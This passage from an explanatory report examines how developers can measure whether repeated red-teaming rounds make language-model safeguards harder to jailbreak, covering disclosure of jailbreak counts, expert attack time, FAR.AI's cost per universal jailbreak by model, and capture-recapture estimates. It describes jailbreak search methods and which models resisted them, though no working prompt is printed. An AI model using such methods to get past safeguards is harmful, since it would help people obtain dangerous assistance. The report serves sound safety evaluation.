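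FLARE-AI can also send reports to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. The university says the centre's experts will review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The experts can also give a flaw a public identification number, so that companies and users can tell they are discussing the same one. An executive order of 2 June created a separate US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

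### What developers could publish without helping attackers

The obvious reason to keep methods secret is that publishing them can help attackers. A jailbreak that took an expert 50 hours to find may take someone else a minute to copy, and even a general description can show an attacker which layer of safeguards to try. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this as a reason for publishing shortened safeguards reports.

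Publishing counts, dates and outcomes reveals much less than publishing the jailbreak techniques themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation publish how many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Anthropic has already published the number of attempts and successes for Fable 5 without revealing a usable technique.

Such figures would let outsiders test Anthropic's 2025 prediction that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic also said that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If each repair took ten days, seven such jailbreaks a year would account for 70 days, close to the upper limit of 73. To check the prediction, outsiders would need only the severity of each jailbreak,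 the date it became public and the date the repair took effect.

Announcing that a serious jailbreak still works might encourage attackers to look for it, so developers have good reason to wait until it is fixed before disclosing it. Cybersecurity researchers traditionally gave companies a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. This reasoning doesn't justify a permanent ban on disclosure.

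For plans that must stay secret longer, *Evaluation Cards* suggests cryptographic commitments. Before testing starts, the developer writes a test plan, uses a program to turn it into a short code called a hash, and publishes the hash. Outsiders can't practically recover a detailed plan from the hash, but changing one word of the plan would produce a different hash. An auditor who later sees the plan can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer didn't rewrite the plan after seeing the results. A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer ran the tests or reported them honestly.

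Developers can make simple counts look better by merging ten reports into one finding or by rating a serious jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Each developer's published statistics would include any cases where it overruled the expert.

A developer might prefer silence to limit its legal risk as well as to avoid helping attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence in court. They suggest that this may be one reason some jailbreak reports go unanswered. Removing the technical details from a record would do little to reduce that risk, because the record would still show when the company learned of a failure, which may be the evidence a plaintiff needs.

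## How to measure whether repeated rounds improve safety

Even complete records of every round can be hard to interpret. Suppose a team finds 20 weaknesses in a model in the first round of testing, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. The developer may have made the model much safer, or the testing may have changed.

### Why a falling count is ambiguous

A team that finds fewer weaknesses in a later round may have had less time. If it found 20 in 400 hours in the first round and 5 in 50 hours in the third, the count fell by three quarters, but the rate of discovery doubled from one every 20 hours to one every 10. Even these rates aren't quite comparable, because testers usually find the easiest weaknesses first, which makes a short round look more productive. Comparing the first 50 hours of each round would be fairer.

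Testers may also find less in a later round because they are tired of the subject or because the best of them have left. They will probably find less if they lose access to live classifier scores, however good the safeguards are.

A change of test method can also have a large effect on the measured success rate. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports the company's own tests of 15 models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single message and 11.16% over several turns, so if a developer's testers switched from conversations to single messages, the success rate could fall by 80% with no change in the model. The same switch could raise the rate for the three Amazon Nova models in the tests, which all resisted conversations better than single messages.

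A rising count can also be misleading, because a developer that brings in its first cybersecurity specialists may find more weaknesses even in a model that has improved.

### Violating prompts per hour in Llama 2

More than 350 people, including experts in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud, red-teamed Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023. Meta measured how many prompts per person per hour drew a prohibited answer. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on the model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds on the version with 7 billion parameters.

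The number of successful prompts per hour of testing is more informative than a raw count, but it depends heavily on how easily testers can repeat a success. A tester who finds a reliable trick can write many successful prompts in an hour, so blocking that trick could lower the rate a lot even if every other weakness remained. The rate also doesn't correct for skill, so early and late rounds are comparable only if similarly skilled testers took part in both.

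Meta also reran the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. On average, each new version rejected 90% of them. Meta trained the model on data from the red-teaming, so it may have trained on some of the prompts it reran.

A developer needs both figures, because a model could reject every old prompt while testers kept finding new ones at the original rate.

### The effort an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute records how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long.

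The 40-fold figure compares the time the expert took to break the first model with a publicly known attack and the time taken to break the second, which required a new one. The 10 minutes spent on the first model doesn't include the time somebody else had spent inventing the known attack, so the ratio doesn't measure how much longer it would take to invent an attack on the second model than on the first. The first model was still easy to break, because real attackers could have used the same public attack. The new attack was also slightly less effective, succeeding on 89% of requests compared with 98%.

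In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. If the testers improved during those six months, the second model would have taken longer than seven hours to break with the skills they had when they attacked the first.

Newer models are usually more capable, which could explain some of their resistance to attacks. The UK AI Security Institute checked this with data from a public contest and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Davies credits most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. This makes it more plausible that repeated testing and repair helped, though it doesn't separate their effect from the effect of a larger budget.

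The improvement was also uneven. On one model, an expert needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of misuse. A developer could therefore report great progress or almost none, depending on which category it chose. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave runs, measures effort in dollars. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, which can show that the model has improved but not that it is secure. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on models from four companies in June and July 2026.

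For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and used a program to combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. The researchers tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Attacks that worked on at least half of the requests in an area moved on to a test with 24 more, and those that passed moved on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

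| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is a lower bound from a more elaborate calculation. That calculation assumes that an attacker screens attacks cheaply first, and it discounts near-duplicates. By the same calculation, a jailbreak of Grok cost between $102 and $206 in the four areas where random search found any, and one of Gemini cost between $307 and $581. The gap is still very large, but comparing $58 directly with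 $14,200 exaggerates it.

The lower bound also depends on how many attacks the testers tried, because it uses the same 3/n rule as the replays described earlier. If FAR.AI tried twice as many attacks and they all failed, its bound would roughly double even though the model was no more secure. A rise in the bound between rounds is therefore evidence of a better repair only if the amount of testing stayed the same.

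Timm and colleagues also ran their attacks on Grok 4.3, so the two versions can be compared directly. The expert-built attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This looks like a repair in biology that didn't improve the other areas.

Even the biology result is uncertain, because the automated judges missed a third of the successful biology answers that people identified. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The errors can't be that evenly spread, since 10 attacks qualified on Grok 4.3, but the judges may still have missed some universal attacks on Grok 4.5. The biology results don't support the launch post's claim that $58 was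 enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested".

The judges' errors are less of a worry for the two strongest models. People checked 200 attacks on the related models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and confirmed no successes.

### Why FAR.AI and expert testers can both be right

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the UK institute found one in every round of its testing. These results are compatible because FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and didn't adjust them to the model's answers, while the institute's testers could adapt and had privileged access. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run on this scale, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

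FAR.AI also tested later, on the released model, after OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. Most of FAR.AI's components came from public sources, so developers had probably seen many of them before.

The $14,200 figure suggests that someone who recombines known methods without learning from the results would struggle against either of the two strongest models. This is useful to know because many attackers probably work in roughly this way. But the figure doesn't measure what it would cost to hire an expert who adapts, so a developer shouldn't use it to dismiss what an expert finds.

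### Separating better attackers from better defences

A developer that tests every new model with new attackers changes both the model and the attackers at once. To separate the effects, it can have the old and new attackers each test both the old and new models. The success rates below are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attackers | 40% | 10% |
| New attackers | 70% | 35% |

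The developer's repairs cut the old attackers' success rate by 30 percentage points and the new attackers' by 35. But the attackers improved almost as much over the same period. If the developer tested each model only with the attackers available at the time, it would see the success rate fall only from 40% to 35% and might conclude that its repairs had achieved almost nothing.

In the table, the old attackers' success fell by three quarters, while the new attackers' fell by only half, probably because some of the repairs were instance fixes. A developer that reran only the old attacks would therefore overstate the improvement.

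Small samples can easily mislead. If each of the four rates comes from 100 independent attempts, the fall from 40% to 35% could well be due to chance, because the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. The fall from 40% to 10% is far too large to be due to chance.

This comparison is easiest with automated attackers, because a developer can save a copy of the program from each round and give every copy the same number of attempts. Tava made part of this comparison by testing each round's generator on the original target, which showed how much the attacker had improved. Human testers can't forget what they have learned, so the developer would have to use their stored attacks, which don't adapt. Outside testers may find that the developer has withdrawn the old model.

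### How ACEA scores each round

A low success rate within a single round can also have several causes. The attack may have been weak, a filter may have stopped a strong attack, or the model may have refused on its own. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a testing platform meant to distinguish these causes.

In each round of ACEA, an attacking program sends a prompt, and a defending program can block it, rewrite it or filter the model's answer. If the defender blocks the prompt, ACEA still sends it to the model but doesn't show the attacker the answer. A judge scores the answer for how much harm the attack would have caused. The attacker gets credit for that potential harm, and the defender gets credit for the harm it removed. ACEA also records whether the defender blocked the prompt, the defender altered the answer, the model refused unaided, or the attack succeeded.

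The researchers checked for leaks by giving the model invented secrets, such as account numbers. If one of these secrets appears in an answer, the judge can tell that the model disclosed it rather than making up something similar.

In one 30-round run with a deliberately minimal defence, the model refused all 30 attacks by itself. No attack succeeded, but the defence hadn't blocked or filtered any of them. A developer that looked only at the overall result might have kept a useless filter and relied on it for its next model.

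The choice of model affected the results more than anything else in the experiments. With the same attacking program and the same weak defence, attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against one model and in none against another. If a developer changes both the filter and the model between rounds, a better overall score is therefore weak evidence that the filter improved.

The scores also varied a lot by chance. When Shen and colleagues ran one pairing three times, attacks succeeded 20%, 0% and 20% of the time. Most of their other results come from single runs of 30 rounds. The attacker started in a different state for one of the four models, so that model's results aren't comparable with those of the other three.

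ACEA's scoring also doesn't measure the original attack's strength when a defence rewrites a prompt, because the platform sends only the rewritten version to the model. Scoring each round doesn't replace comparing old and new attackers, since the attacker can adapt between rounds. A developer could combine the two methods by saving ACEA's attacks and trying them on both versions of a model.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

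Developers also want to know how many weaknesses nobody has found. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many have marks. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the lake's fish.

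Suppose two teams test the same model separately. The first finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 findings are half of the total, the model has about 20 weaknesses:

total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of an estimated 20, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 24, and 7 would give about 17.

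The calculation assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false. Suppose the model really has 60 weaknesses, 10 easy to find and 50 hard. The first team finds 80% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones, or 8 + 4 = 12. The second finds 70% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 7 + 3 = 10. If the teams work independently, they would have about 6 findings in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula would again give a total of about 20, which implies that four weaknesses remain unfound, when the true number is 44.

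The model also has to stay the same. If the developer repairs the first team's 12 findings before the second team starts, the overlap may be zero, in which case the formula gives no answer. Retraining can also create new weaknesses that the first team had no chance to find. These make the overlap smaller and the estimate too high.

If the second team reads the first team's reports, it will probably find many of the same weaknesses, which makes the estimated total too low. Teams with different specialties, such as software flaws and persuasion, may find almost none of the same weaknesses, which makes the estimate too high. The overlap also depends on whether the developer compares exact prompts or techniques.

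A developer that wants to try this should therefore freeze one version of the model, use two teams with similar skills, and keep them apart until both have finished. Even then, it should treat the result as a rough minimum. A high estimate is the most useful, because it gives a developer that had planned to stop testing a good reason to continue.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Repeated testing makes more sense if each repair leaves fewer weaknesses for attackers. Security researchers argued about this in the 2000s. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, examined records of flaws in widely used software and could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. If so, the program had so many flaws that removing a few made little difference. Announcing a flaw could also do harm, because attackers would learn about it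 before many users had installed the repair.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion from seven and a half years of records for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. It analysed flaws present since the start of the study separately, so that flaws in newer code wouldn't obscure the trend. Reports of the old flaws became significantly less frequent, but progress was slow, and the flaws' median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

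The two results are compatible. Rescorla found no clear evidence of depletion but did not rule it out, and OpenBSD may have had unusually careful developers.

Depletion is harder to establish for AI models because retraining can alter a model's behaviour almost anywhere, whereas Ozment and Schechter could follow a flaw in code that stayed the same for years. There are also far more possible attacks than anyone could block individually. FAR.AI's 67 components alone can form over 100 million combinations. Many of these probably exploit the same few weaknesses, though, so a good class fix could remove many of them at once.

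Rescorla's concern about slow repairs applies strongly to open models, because the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded. It mostly doesn't apply to models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can protect everyone at once.

His argument also depended on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw on their own. When two teams working separately find many of the same weaknesses, attackers probably will too, so fixing them is clearly worthwhile. A weakness that only one expert found, after several weeks of work, is less urgent to fix unless the method becomes public.

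Evidence from AI models suggests that developers can block the easy attacks while hard ones remain. In the UK institute's tests, for example, universal jailbreaks for biological misuse became much harder to find but did not disappear. For now, developers are more likely to succeed in making attacks harder than in eliminating them.

### From attack effort to estimated risk

A developer still has to decide how much effort is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to turn attack effort into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The paper's example covers a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who have less than $30,000 to spend.

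Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone would need to cause large-scale harm. Each red-teamer then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each one succeeds with over time. When a red-teamer would have lost an account, the developer tells them but leaves the account open, and adds the time it would take to get another. A separate team measures how long that takes.

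The developer combines these results with four estimates: how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much damage a success would cause. The safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt take longer, so more people give up.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Half of them are willing to spend that long, and 10% of those succeed, which gives one successful attack a year. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days and only one person in ten will spend 90 days, successful attacks fall to 0.2 a year at the same success rate. If there would be 0.1 a year without any AI assistance, the assistant adds 0.9 attacks a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them.

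This makes the 40-fold increase in the institute's results look less impressive. Someone prepared to work for 30 days is unlikely to give up over another seven hours, particularly if one universal jailbreak then works for every request. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did, and account bans would add time. But a developer that reported only the ratio would leave out whether the delay is long enough to make people stop, which matters most in this model.

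The time a developer takes to fix a new jailbreak also matters. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk doesn't exceed the limit until three months later, because attackers need time to carry out their plans. A developer that repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore keep the risk below the limit. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, which would leave a comfortable margin.

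However, the one-month figure is an arbitrary choice, and the three-month figure depends on example values. If a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within a few days, a repair after one month would come much too late. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak is widely publicized.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Some of the uncertainty matters less when a developer compares two rounds. If the developer overestimates the number of attempts by a factor of ten, its risk estimates for both rounds will be ten times too high, but the ratio between them won't change. The same is true if it misjudges the damage from each success. An error in how long attackers persist doesn't cancel out, because that estimate determines whether an extra week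 of work would deter most attackers or hardly any.
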